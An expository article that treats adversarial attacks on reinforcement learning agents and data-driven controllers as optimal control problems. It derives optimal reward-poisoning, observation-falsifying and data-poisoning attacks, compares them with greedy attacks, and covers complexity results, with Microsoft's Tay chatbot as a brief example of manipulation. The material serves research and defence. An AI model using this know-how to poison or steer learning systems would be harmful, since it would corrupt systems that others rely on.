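# Adversarial control of deep reinforcement learning agents: how hard attacks are to compute and what they cost

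## How an attack on a sequential decision-maker becomes a control problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists strategy games, autonomous driving and mobile robots among its applications. An adversarial attack deliberately interferes with the information the agent receives or the moves it makes, to make it fail or behave as the attacker wishes. Researchers call the attacked agent the victim.

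*Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* (Ma, 2021) gives the chatbot Tay as a real example. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, where it learned from its conversations, and malicious users soon had it posting offensive messages. Those users improvised, but a more careful attacker would work out which messages, in which order, would produce the desired behaviour with the least effort. This is a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a system that changes over time.

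### The agent and its environment

The usual model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a run, r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

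The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how much the entry changes.

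A table is impractical when the state is a camera image, because there are too many possible images to list. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that computes Q-values or actions from the state. A well-known example, the deep Q-network (DQN), stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it.

### The control problem

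Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, proposed optimal control as the mathematical foundation for the study of attacks. An optimal control problem has a state x(t), which describes the system at step t, and a control input u(t), which the controller chooses. The dynamics f determine what happens next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A running cost g(x(t), u(t)) falls due at every step, and a terminal cost h(x(T)) grades the state in which the system ends up. The controller starts from a known x(0) and solves

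minimise, over u(0), …, u(T−1): h(x(T)) + the sum of g(x(t), u(t)) for t = 0, …, T−1

with each u(t) restricted to a set of permitted inputs. Where chance enters the dynamics, the controller minimises the expected total. It then usually needs a rule that maps each state to an input, since a list of inputs fixed in advance cannot respond to what has happened.

In an attack, the victim is part of the system under control and the attacker is the controller. The input is whatever the attacker alters. The running cost typically measures the effort of altering it, and the terminal cost measures how far the result falls short of the attacker's aim. An attacker who accepts only one outcome can set the terminal cost of all others to infinity. Some attackers have no fixed final step and want the victim to misbehave for as long as possible. The running cost, rather than the terminal cost, then accounts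 for the harm.

Zhu points out that this form requires the total cost to be the sum of the costs at each step. The risk of detection may not add up this way, since ten small changes in a row can look more suspicious than ten scattered ones. To capture the difference, the attacker has to expand the state to include the pattern of past changes.

### What the attacker has to keep track of

The formula does not specify what x(t) contains, which depends on whether the victim is still learning. The tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (Radanović, Singla and colleagues, 2022) separates test-time attacks, which target an agent that follows a policy it has already learned, from training-time attacks, which target an agent that is still learning. In both cases, the attack state x(t) contains everything the attacker's best next move depends on.

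Against a fixed policy, the attack state is essentially the state of the environment. Suppose the attacker can falsify what the victim observes. At each step, the attacker shows the victim a false observation, the victim takes the action its policy prescribes for that observation, and the environment moves to its next state. Since the policy never changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment's dynamics. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the attacker then faces its own Markov decision process, in which the false observations are the actions. Within a step, the attacker must keep track of what has already happened, such as the observation shown and the action chosen, but it can discard this information when the next step begins. If the victim's policy uses past observations, the attack state must include those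 observations too.

A victim that is still learning may later respond differently to the same observation, so the attacker also needs to know what the victim has learned so far. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) formulate this problem for Q-learning in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack state contains the current state, the action, the next state, the reward and the victim's entire Q-table. The attacker adds δ to the reward r, and the dynamics are the update rule above with r + δ in place of r.

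For other agents, they assume an internal state that determines the victim's current behaviour and its next update. In a DQN, they take this state to be the network's weights and the contents of the replay buffer. By the same definition, it must also include the state of the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights. Many optimisers keep running averages of earlier adjustments, so two victims with identical weights but different averages will react differently to the same false reward. The buffer matters because a reward that the attacker falsified long ago can still turn up in a training sample.

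### Channels and access

Attackers differ in which channels they can alter. The table lists the main ones and how altering each affects the two kinds of victim.

| Channel | What the attacker alters | Fixed policy | Learning victim, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | What the victim perceives; the environment stays as it was | Acts as if it were in another situation | Learns from false descriptions of where it was |
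| Rewards | The number the victim receives | Behaves as before | Shifts its value estimates, and later its policy |
| Actions | The action that reaches the environment | Its choice has no effect, or a different one | Credits the outcome to the wrong action |
| Environment | The true state, or the rule by which it changes | Has to act in situations of the attacker's making | Learns how a manipulated world works |
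| Opponent's moves | The behaviour of another agent in the same environment | Meets play that its policy handles badly | Adapts to the attacker's play |

Some of these channels are easier to reach than others. Ma notes that rewards in recommendation systems come from clicks and ratings, which any user can fake, while overwriting an agent's actions directly is difficult in practice and may require an insider. Attacking through an opponent requires no tampering with data, which Ma thinks can make the attack harder to detect. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) cites work by Gleave and colleagues in which an opponent's policy alone defeated victims in zero-sum games, even victims that had trained against copies of themselves. Wu and colleagues also list the policy itself as a target, but an attacker who can rewrite its weights at will has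 little of the control problem left to solve.

The most intrusive attack channel does not necessarily do the most damage. McMahan and colleagues computed optimal attacks on a victim crossing a grid of 100 cells, some filled with lava, and let the attacker act only in two unguarded regions. The victim earned a reward of 3 without interference, −100 when the attacker falsified its observations, and −160 when the attacker replaced its actions. It earned 0 when the attacker could move it to another cell, because a victim that lands in lava walks straight out if it knows where it is.

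Whatever the channel, the attacker is limited because large changes attract notice and some changes are physically impossible. A common limit is a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make at one step.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the victim's internals, and a black-box attack does not. According to Zhu (2019), *Adversarial Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, an attacker who knows the dynamics f can plan, while one who does not must learn them or use reinforcement learning. Many attackers fall between these cases. The white-box attacker of Zhang and colleagues sees the victim's Q-table at every step and is unable to predict only chance events. In Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker knows the victim's update rule and current model but not the distribution of future data,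 so it cannot evaluate the expected cost it is trying to minimise. An attacker with no inside knowledge can prepare its changes against a substitute for the victim, as in the black-box experiments of *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### One step or many

Much of the research on adversarial attacks concerns image classifiers, which Zhu's formulation covers as a degenerate case where the attacker acts only once. The state x(0) is the clean image, the control input u(0) is the list of changes to its pixels, and the dynamics are x(1) = x(0) + u(0). The running cost is the distance between the two images, and the terminal cost is infinite if the classifier still assigns the original label.

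Poisoning a batch of training data also takes one step. The input u(0) is the whole training set, and the dynamics are the training procedure that turns it into a finished model. This step can still be difficult because the attacker has to search over possible training sets and work out what model the victim would train on each one considered. But the difficulty has nothing to do with time. Zhu's 2019 slides quote Steve Wright as saying, "One-step control is not control," and Zhu warns that control theory may have few ready-made algorithms for this case.

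When the victim updates after each item of data, or acts in an environment that reacts, each input alters the state from which the attacker must make its next choice. The same changes made in a different order can therefore have a different effect. This is true even if the victim's policy is fixed. When an attacker falsifies a video game frame by frame, each false frame leads to an action, and that action determines which frame comes next.

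Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small example. An agent moves left or right along a chain of five positions. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. Without an attack, the agent learns to go right. The attacker wants it to learn "right" everywhere except in the leftmost position, where it should keep going left into the wall. A greedy attack minimises only the current step's cost, so it adjusts the reward to make the agent rate the desired action highest in its current position. But the agent starts near the goal, where the desired action is "right", so it goes right, reaches the goal and starts again. If it never explores at random, it never reaches the leftmost position and the greedy attack never succeeds.

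An attacker who plans for cost over many future steps can reach the target. The attacker first teaches the agent to go left, contrary to the final aim, then teaches it the desired action at the wall, and finally restores "right" in the other positions. An attacker who only compared the agent with the target at each step would not start by teaching it to go left.

### Three meanings of "hard"

The difficulty of such attacks involves three questions: whether the attacker can compute the optimal attack, meaning one with the lowest possible total cost; whether the attacker can find any attack that works; and whether the attacker has the resources to carry it out. For the second question, Zhang and colleagues define an attack in their setting as feasible if, over an unlimited run, the expected number of steps on which the victim departs from the target behaviour is finite.

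The cost of an attack can be measured as the total size of the changes, the number of steps altered, the number of steps until the victim reaches the target, or the queries and computing time needed to prepare the attack. A short burst of very large changes would have a low cost if measured by the number of steps altered, but possibly a very high one if measured by total size. In their online-poisoning work, Zhang and colleagues add the size of each change to a weighted measure of how far the victim still is from the attacker's goal. In the 2020 reward-poisoning paper, the cost is the number of steps on which the victim is off target, and changes within the perturbation budget add nothing to it.

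The three questions can have different answers for the same victim. A multi-armed bandit is a simple sequential learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and learns from the reward it gets. Suppose an attacker wants it to settle on a mediocre arm. Ma considers an attack that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the learner picks any other arm. Against bandit algorithms with a standard performance guarantee, the attack succeeds if the amount exceeds the largest gap in average reward between the target arm and a better one, and fails if the amount is smaller. The attacker can therefore find a working attack without optimisation, by choosing a large enough amount. However, the attack is wasteful because it subtracts the full amount even from arms that were barely better than the target, and the total size of the changes grows with the amount chosen.

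McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker can compute the optimal attack on a fixed policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, provided the environment is finite and its rewards take finitely many values. But if the permitted changes are narrow enough, even this attack may achieve nothing.

Zhu cautioned in 2018 that a unified view of attacks as control problems "does not automatically produce efficient solutions", because the dynamics of a machine-learning victim are usually highly nonlinear and complex, and an attacker without white-box access does not fully know them. Later work on computing optimal attacks supports this caution. McMahan and colleagues reviewed training-time attacks on actions and rewards and concluded that none was truly optimal. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) derives an optimal corruption of the victim's data for a linear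 system with quadratic costs and leaves nonlinear control to future work. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), Bose, Lessard and colleagues treat the victim's parameters as the state and the poisoned data as the input, and obtain an upper bound on the harm an attacker can do to any learning algorithm of this form. They could compute the bound efficiently for two kinds of learner, one that estimates an average and one that separates two classes with a linear rule.

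## Victims for which the optimal attack can be computed

In principle, an attacker can solve a control problem by working backwards. At the final step only one decision remains, so the attacker finds the lowest-cost input for each possible attack state. It then moves back one step and, for each state, picks the input that minimises the cost of that step plus the lowest remaining cost from the next state, which it has already computed. This method is called dynamic programming, and the lowest remaining cost from attack state x at step t is called the value function, V(t, x).

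Working backwards to find the optimal attack requires writing down the value function. This is possible when the function has a short formula or when there are few enough attack states to list its values in a table. No table can cover every state if the attack state contains real numbers. A single-step attack has no later steps to work backwards from, so whether the attacker can compute the optimal attack depends on the structure of one large optimisation problem.

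### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

In his 2019 talk, Zhu introduces the best-known case with the words "When we know the optimal attack". The dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. Suppose the attack state is a single number x, the victim's distance from the attacker's target, and that it changes as follows:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

At each step the attacker pays r u(t)² for the size of its input and q x(t+1)² for the distance that remains, where r and q are positive. After the last step there is nothing left to pay, so the value function is P x² with P = 0. Now suppose that the value function at step t+1 is P(t+1) x² for some number P(t+1), and let S = q + P(t+1). At step t the attacker has to minimise

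r u² + S (a x + b u)²

This is a parabola in u. Setting its slope to zero gives the best input, and substituting that input back gives the value function one step earlier:

u = − a b S x / (r + b² S)

V(t, x) = P(t) x², where P(t) = a² r S / (r + b² S)

The value function is again a number times x², so the attacker only has to update that number from step to step, using the Riccati recursion. The attacker's best input u is always a fixed multiple of x. Adding zero-mean noise to the dynamics raises the expected cost by an amount that the attacker cannot influence, and the rule for u stays the same.

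The derivation needs both assumptions. If the dynamics had a squared term, the expression to minimise would no longer be a parabola, and the value function would become more complicated with each step back. Even a perturbation budget makes the formula invalid, because the best input stops being a multiple of x once it reaches the limit. But standard software still reliably solves the problem with a budget over a fixed number of steps.

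As an example, take a victim that learns a single parameter w with a learning rate of 0.1. It starts from w(0) = 0 and updates

w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.1 d(t)

where d(t) is a training signal under the attacker's control. The attacker wants w to be 1 and pays d(t)² + (w(t+1) − 1)² at every step, without end. With x = w − 1, this is the problem above with a = r = q = 1 and b = 0.1.

Starting from P = 0, the recursion gives 0.99, 1.95, 2.87, 3.72 and so on, rising towards a limit where P no longer changes. At that limit, P = S / (1 + 0.01 S) with S = 1 + P. This simplifies to S² − S − 100 = 0, whose positive root is about 10.51. The victim starts at distance 1 from the target, so the total cost is P, or about 9.51, and the first push is 0.1 S / (1 + 0.01 S), or about 0.951.

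A greedy attacker minimises d² + (w + 0.1 d − 1)² alone, which amounts to using the same formula with S = 1.

| | Optimal attack | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| First push | 0.951 | 0.099 |
| Steps until the distance has halved | 7 | 70 |
| Total cost of the pushes | 4.99 | 0.50 |
| Total cost of the remaining distance | 4.52 | 49.75 |
| Total cost | 9.51 | 50.25 |

The greedy attacker's penalty for pushes is a tenth of the optimal attacker's, but its total penalty is more than five times as large. It weighs each push against the improvement at one step, although the victim keeps that improvement at every later step. Planned attacks also beat greedy ones on nonlinear learners, for which no formula gives the optimal attack.

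### Steering a forecaster

Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, apply the recursion to an autoregressive forecaster. This victim predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the most recent values plus a constant. To predict further ahead, it feeds its own predictions back into the sum. The forecaster has finished training, so its weights stay fixed. The attacker alters the series by adding u(t) to the random noise that enters at each step.

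The attack state z is the list of the last p values, with a 1 in front to handle the constant terms. If the series also follows a linear rule, its next state is Az + B(u + noise), where the matrix A holds the true weights and the column B puts the input in the right entry of the state. The forecasts are Cz, where C holds the forecaster's weights, which are estimates and may differ from the true ones. The attacker minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the forecasts and their target values, plus λu². It can weight the gaps to focus on forecasts for the next day, on all forecasts about one final day, or on every forecast.

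Because the target need not be zero, the value function has a linear and a constant term as well as a quadratic one:

V(t, z) = zᵀP(t)z + zᵀq(t) + c(t)

For an attack on next-day forecasts y with target values y†, the recursion for P is

P(t) = CᵀQC + AᵀPA − AᵀPB BᵀPA / (λ + BᵀPB)

with P on the right-hand side taken at step t+1. The matrix Q picks out the forecasts that matter to the attacker. The first term is the cost of a bad forecast now. The second is the cost carried forward if the attacker adds nothing at this step but acts optimally at all later ones, and the third is the saving from the best input at this step. A similar recursion gives q, and the best input is

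u(t) = − (Bᵀq + 2BᵀPAz) / (2(λ + BᵀPB))

with P and q again taken at step t+1. Each step back requires only a few multiplications of matrices with p+1 rows, so the computing time grows in proportion to the length of the attack. One feature of the problem makes this simpler than an attack on an agent: the forecaster only watches, and its predictions do not affect the series.

Chen and Zhu compared this attack with a greedy one on a simulated series that swings around zero. Each value was 0.4 times the last, minus 0.3 times the one before, minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus a little noise. The forecaster's weights were slightly off, at 0.41, −0.29 and −0.68. The attacker wanted the next-day forecasts to swing half as widely as the series would have without interference. Attacks were scored by a penalty that combined the gaps between the forecasts and the attacker's targets with the size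 of the attacker's inputs. Over 50 runs of 15 steps, the average penalty was 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the optimal attack and 1,492 with the greedy attack.

The greedy attacker would have done far better to do nothing, because each correction it makes creates a larger error for it to correct later. To correct the next forecast, it shifts the latest value of the series, which the forecaster gives a weight of 0.41. The shifted value has a weight of −0.29 one step later and −0.68 a step after that. Without an attack, the swings in the series grow by less than 2% a step. With the coefficients and the value of λ used in the experiment, the greedy rule eventually makes the series grow by about a fifth at every step. This drives the forecasts away from their targets, whereas in the one-parameter example the greedy rule was only slow.

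When the series follows a nonlinear rule, the optimal attack generally has no closed formula. Chen and Zhu instead approximate the dynamics as linear around a trial run, solve the linear problem, and repeat with the improved run. They do this inside model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. They tested the method on a nonlinear model of the growth of US gross national product, trying to pull all forecasts of the final quarter towards 1%. The attacker's objective, where lower is better, averaged 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ with no attack, 3.23 × 10⁻⁴ with a greedy attack and 3.03 × 10⁻⁴ with the planned one. Planning lowered it by only about 6% compared with the greedy attack, so the much larger gap in the linear experiment depends heavily on the particular series.

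The attacker can also plan an attack without knowing the dynamics or the forecaster. In another simulation, it observed for 17 steps, then repeatedly fitted linear models to the most recent data and used them to plan. Its average cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker that knew the true nonlinear dynamics and the forecaster. Most of the difference came from a chaotic period soon after the attack began, before the estimates had settled.

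### Finite environments

If the attack state has finitely many values, the value function fits in a table, whatever the form of the dynamics and costs. The polynomial-time result by McMahan and colleagues for attacks on a fixed policy relies on this. They split each step of the victim's interaction with its environment into four moments and treat each as a separate decision for the attacker.

| Moment | What the attacker has seen in this step | What it may change | What happens next |
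|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True state | The state | The environment produces an observation |
| 2 | State, observation | The observation | The victim chooses an action |
| 3 | State, observation, action | The action | The environment produces a reward |
| 4 | State, observation, action, reward | The reward | The victim receives it, and the next step begins |

The entries in the second column are the states of the attacker's Markov decision process, and the permitted changes are its actions. Which changes are permitted can depend on everything in that column. For example, an attacker might use only false images that resemble the true one. Permitting only the true value in a channel rules out attacks on that channel.

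The attacker earns a reward only at the fourth of the four moments. If it wants to harm the victim, its reward is the negative of the victim's. If it wants the victim to follow a target policy, its reward is 1 when the victim's action matches that policy and 0 otherwise. The discount factor becomes the fourth root of the original, so that four moments are discounted as much as one original step. An optimal policy in this process is an optimal attack, and ordinary planning algorithms will find it.

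The number of attack states is the number of combinations of state, observation, action and reward. For the grid of 100 cells described earlier, where the victim has five actions and can receive three different rewards, there are 210,100 attack states, which is a small problem for a computer. If the victim sees the true state and both its policy and the rewards are deterministic, an attacker that makes one change per step needs only the 100 cells as states at each time step.

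The result depends on several conditions besides a fixed policy. If the policy uses past observations, each one it remembers multiplies the number of attack states. If the attacker alters rewards, they must take finitely many values. The attacker must see the state, observation, action and reward as they arise. To plan in advance, it must also know the environment and the policy, although an attacker without that knowledge can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of trials against the same victim. The computation time is polynomial in the number of states, which is of little use when each state is a camera image, so optimal attacks on fixed deep policies need other methods.

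McMahan and colleagues extend the result to some environments with too many states to list. In a linear environment, the probability of each next state is found by multiplying the matching entries of two lists, one of features of the current state and action and one of numbers for the next state, and adding the products. Their theorem requires the observations, the rewards and the victim's policy to have the same form. The attacker's process is then linear too, with at most one more feature than the larger of the two original feature lists. They attribute this to treating the four moments separately, since a single transition from one true state to the next would multiply the policy by the dynamics.

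However, the proof has a gap because it verifies the linear formula only for transitions that can occur. The formula also gives a positive probability to some that cannot, such as the true state changing while the victim chooses its action. A simpler argument works for attacks on observations alone, when the victim would otherwise see the true state. The attacker can average the environment's features over the actions the victim would take on seeing the false observation. With these averages as features, the probability of the next state is again an inner product, even if the victim's policy is not linear.

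### Why the defence can be harder than the attack

The attacker's problem is easy in these cases because the victim's policy is given. Defending the victim requires choosing its policy while assuming that the attacker will then find the best attack on it. McMahan and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds.

They prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. No known algorithm solves all problems of this kind in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In the proof, the attacker can falsify the observation in only one way in each state, so the victim has to act on observations that may look the same in different states. Choosing the best policy under those conditions was already known to be NP-hard.

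Without false observations, the difficulty disappears in a fully observable environment with finitely many states and rewards. The victim and the attacker take turns, and each can see what the other has done. If the attacker can replace the victim's action a with a permitted action a†, and wants only to do harm, the victim can work backwards from the last step:

V(t, s) = max over a, min over permitted a†, of [ r(s, a†) + expected V(t+1, s′) ]

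Here V is the highest return the victim can guarantee from state s. When the number of steps is finite, a similar calculation covers attackers with other aims. On the grid, the victim knew which two regions were unguarded, and its defensive policy took a path between them and still earned the full reward of 3.

### Poisoning a batch of data

Polynomial-time planning does not apply to a victim that has yet to learn its policy. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) found a tractable case among victims that learn once from a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker sees all the data, knows the learning algorithm, and may change any reward by any amount. It wants the victim to learn a target policy π† while keeping the overall size of the reward changes as small as possible.

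For a victim with finitely many states and actions, learning has two stages. The victim estimates the transition probabilities from how often each next state occurs, and the reward R(s, a) from the average of the recorded rewards. It then computes the Q-values for this estimated environment and takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The attacker has to choose rewards that satisfy

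Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected Q(s′, π†(s′)), for every s and a

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every action a other than π†(s)

The first line would normally contain a maximum over the actions available in s′, which would make the problem much harder. But the second line guarantees that the target action has the highest Q-value, so the attacker can replace the maximum with that action's Q-value. Changing the rewards does not affect the transition probabilities, so they are constants, and every condition is linear in the unknown rewards and Q-values.

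This makes the problem convex, which means that a mixture of any two permitted solutions is also permitted, and any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Standard software can find it. The small margin ε makes the target policy the only optimal one, but may make the attack slightly larger than necessary.

Ma and colleagues prove that, if every state and action appears in the data, some change of rewards will teach this victim any target policy. They also bound the cost in advance. Let Δ be the largest amount by which another action's original Q-value exceeds the target action's, plus ε, or zero if that is negative. When the attacker measures cost as the square root of the sum of squared changes, the optimal cost lies between

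½ (1 − γ) Δ √n and ½ (1 + γ) Δ √T

where T is the number of records and n is the smallest number of records for any state and action. In a two-state test with γ = 0.9, staying put earned 1 and moving earned 0, and the attacker wanted the victim always to move. With ε = 1 and one record per state and action, the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The optimal attack swapped the rewards of the two actions, at a cost of 2. The bounds are easy to compute from clean data, but they leave a wide range.

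The measure of cost also determines what an optimal attack looks like. In a maze, the attacker wanted the victim to take a short route through cells with a penalty of 10 each. Under the squared measure, the attack spread changes along both routes. When the attacker instead minimised the sum of the absolute changes, it changed only the reward for one action at the goal, raising it by 3.27. The benefit of reaching the goal early then outweighed the penalties.

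The other victim in the paper controls a linear system with quadratic costs. It estimates the dynamics and the cost function from its records, then uses the Riccati equation to solve for the best control rule. Here the attacker can only choose a target action that is a linear function of the state and optimal for some permitted cost function. Once the attacker fixes such a target, the equations that connect it to the estimated costs become linear, for much the same reason as before.

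The obstacle is how the victim estimates its costs. It finds the quadratic function that best fits the recorded rewards, subject to sign conditions which ensure, for example, that a large control input never counts as a benefit. The attack problem therefore contains a second, constrained optimisation problem. Without the sign conditions, the attacker could replace this inner problem with linear equations for the point where no small change improves the fit. But the victim's estimate may lie at the edge of what the conditions allow, where those equations need not hold.

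Ma and colleagues get around this by solving an easier, convex surrogate problem. They drop the sign conditions from the victim's fit and require the attacker to choose rewards for which the unrestricted fit satisfies them anyway. Any solution also works against the real victim, but the surrogate excludes some attacks that would have worked, possibly including the one that changes the rewards least. In a small example they give, the number a ≥ 0 that minimises (a + 3)² is 0. If the minimisation is unrestricted and its result must then satisfy a ≥ 0, there is no solution, because the unrestricted minimum is at −3. The surrogate attack problem does have a solution as long as the attacker derives its target from a permitted cost function of its own.

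In one test, the victim learned to drive a simulated vehicle from 400 records. With clean data it learned to steer to the origin, and with poisoned data it learned to stop close to a point one unit away. The attack cost was 0.73 under the squared measure, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards measured the same way. When the attacker minimised the sum of absolute changes instead, it needed to alter only 10 of the 400 rewards. Both attacks are small, but because they come from the surrogate, they have not been shown to be the smallest possible.

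## What makes the problem hard when the victim is nonlinear or high-dimensional

An attacker targeting a deep reinforcement learning agent that is still learning generally faces nonlinear dynamics, a value function too large for a table, and a nonconvex problem. A trained agent has fixed weights, but it usually receives too many different observations to list in a table.

### Updates that multiply the attacker's input

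The one-parameter victim in the earlier example simply added the training signal to its parameter. Online least squares is almost as simple, but its updates are nonlinear. The victim multiplies each number in a list of features x by a weight and adds up the products, which gives its prediction w·x of a number y. After each example it corrects the weights:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η (w(t)·x(t) − y(t)) x(t)

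where η is the learning rate. If the attacker supplies the examples, the update multiplies its input x by the victim's weights, and then by x again.

Nonlinear programming, which is numerical optimisation with a nonlinear objective or constraints, can handle the whole attack as one problem. The unknowns are the inputs and weights at every step, and the update rule becomes equality constraints that connect them. When the rule is nonlinear, these constraints generally make the problem nonconvex, because a mixture of two permitted solutions is not always permitted. For a victim with a single weight of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and y = 1, the input x = 1 leaves the weight at 1, and x = −1 lowers it to 0.8. The midpoint of these two solutions is x = 0 with a new weight of 0.9, but x = 0 leaves the weight at 1. In a nonconvex problem, a solver may stop at a plan that no small change improves, although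 a much better plan exists elsewhere.

Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, looked for the shortest sequence of examples that moves this victim's weights from a given start to a given target. They describe the controller as a teacher, but an attacker who wants to reach the target in the fewest steps has the same problem. The controller knows the update rule and the starting weights. In their experiments, the absolute value of y and the length of the feature list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) were each limited to at most 1.

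Their analysis uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal path must satisfy. They first replace the separate updates with a continuous motion, which is a good approximation when η is small. The principle then attaches to each point on the path a list of numbers p, called the co-state, which gives the change in the remaining time for a small change in each weight. At every moment the best input minimises

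(y − w·x)(p·x)

and the minimum must equal −1, because on an optimal path the remaining time falls by one second per second. The controller needs p only along the path, whereas dynamic programming needs the value function everywhere. It can guess p at the start, follow the equations forwards, and adjust the guess until the path ends at the target. However, a path can satisfy the conditions without being optimal. Between the weights (−2, 1) and (1, 0), Lessard and colleagues found two such paths, and they took different amounts of time.

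The conditions also revealed that the controller can keep y at its maximum throughout and that some optimal path always stays in a two-dimensional plane. A least-squares victim with a thousand weights is therefore no harder to steer than one with two, so high dimension alone does not make an attack hard to compute. The proof relies on the least-squares update and does not extend to neural networks.

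With η = 0.01, nonlinear programming solved three tasks in 151, 153 and 259 steps. A greedy controller, which brings the weights as close as possible to the target at each step, needed 219, 241 and 310. The gap was much larger in a second set of tasks, where the weights also had to turn through a right angle.

| Length of the weight vector, start → target | Steps, nonlinear programming | Steps, greedy |
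|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 148 | 233 |
| 4 → 2 | 221 | 721 |
| 8 → 4 | 292 | 2,667 |
| 16 → 8 | 346 | 10,581 |

The paper lists the starts and targets the other way round, but that cannot be right. Under the stated limits, the squared length of the weight vector can grow by only about 0.005 per step, so going from length 1 to length 2 would take about 600 steps, not 148. The same limit explains why the greedy controller is slow. Long weight vectors shrink quickly but grow slowly, and the greedy controller shortens the vector too much on the way to the target. In the last task, growing back from a length of 3.5 to 8 would take about 10,000 steps. Lessard and colleagues write that greedy control can do "arbitrarily worse" than the optimum, but they support this with these four tasks, not a proof.

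### Victims that solve their own optimisation problem

Some victims, like the linear controller that Ma and colleagues poisoned, respond to data by solving an optimisation problem instead of making one small update. The attacker's problem is then bilevel, meaning that it contains the victim's optimisation problem.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, consider a victim that fits a controller to recorded inputs and outputs of a linear system. In the main method they attack, the victim fits the controller's parameters by least squares, so the parameters depend linearly on the recorded inputs. If the outputs vary enough, an attacker who can change the inputs without limit can make the victim learn any chosen parameters. Limiting the changes makes the most harmful attack much harder to find, because the attacker must maximise a convex function,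 which can have a separate local maximum at each corner of the permitted region. If each of 100 recorded inputs can move up or down by a fixed amount, there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners. Changing the outputs makes the problem harder still, because they enter a matrix that the victim inverts. A limit on the number of altered records adds a yes-or-no choice for each record. Russo and Proutiere settle for a local optimum, and report that small, well-chosen changes could still make the controlled system unstable.

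*Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on a controller that repeatedly plans 25 steps ahead, using recordings of the system's past behaviour. The attacker knows all the controller's parameters and adds errors to its latest measurements to push the planned inputs towards values the attacker chooses. If the controller had no limits on inputs and outputs, its plan would be a linear function of these errors and the attack problem would be convex. With limits, the formula for the plan depends on which limits the plan reaches. For a simulated quadrotor, the controller limits nine quantities at each of the 25 steps. Each can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 3²²⁵ combinations, or about 10¹⁰⁷, although most of them may never occur.

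Yu and colleagues call this problem NP-hard to solve exactly, but they cite a general textbook on bilevel optimisation and do not prove the claim for their attack. Their method solves an easier problem by treating the controller's response as linear for small errors. On the quadrotor, the resulting attack caused more than ten times the tracking error of random noise of the same size. Nobody knows how close it is to the optimal attack.

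### Too many coordinates

If a learner has 30 weights and reads examples with 30 features, and the attacker sees each example before altering it, the attack state has 60 coordinates. A table with ten values per coordinate has 10⁶⁰ cells. A computer that filled in a billion cells per second would need 10⁵¹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, prove that a cleverer choice of grid does not remove this growth in general. Their state consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the input of m such numbers. Costs are bounded, continue without end and are discounted by a factor α per step. The next state is random and has a probability density. Both the density and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change at no more than a fixed rate as the state or input changes.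 The algorithm can ask for their values at any points it chooses. To compute the value function to within ε everywhere, it needs, in the worst case, a number of queries of the order of

(1 / ((1 − α)² ε))²ⁿ⁺ᵐ

The exponent is 2n + m because the density depends on the current state, the next state and the input. If randomness quickly removes the effect of the starting state, the factor (1 − α)² becomes 1 − α. Grid methods achieve both bounds up to a constant factor.

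In the proof, an algorithm that makes fewer queries leaves the density unchecked in some small regions. Changing the density slightly there can make lower-cost states more likely without affecting any answer the algorithm received. The algorithm must then give the same result for the original and altered problems, but their true value functions differ by more than 2ε, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

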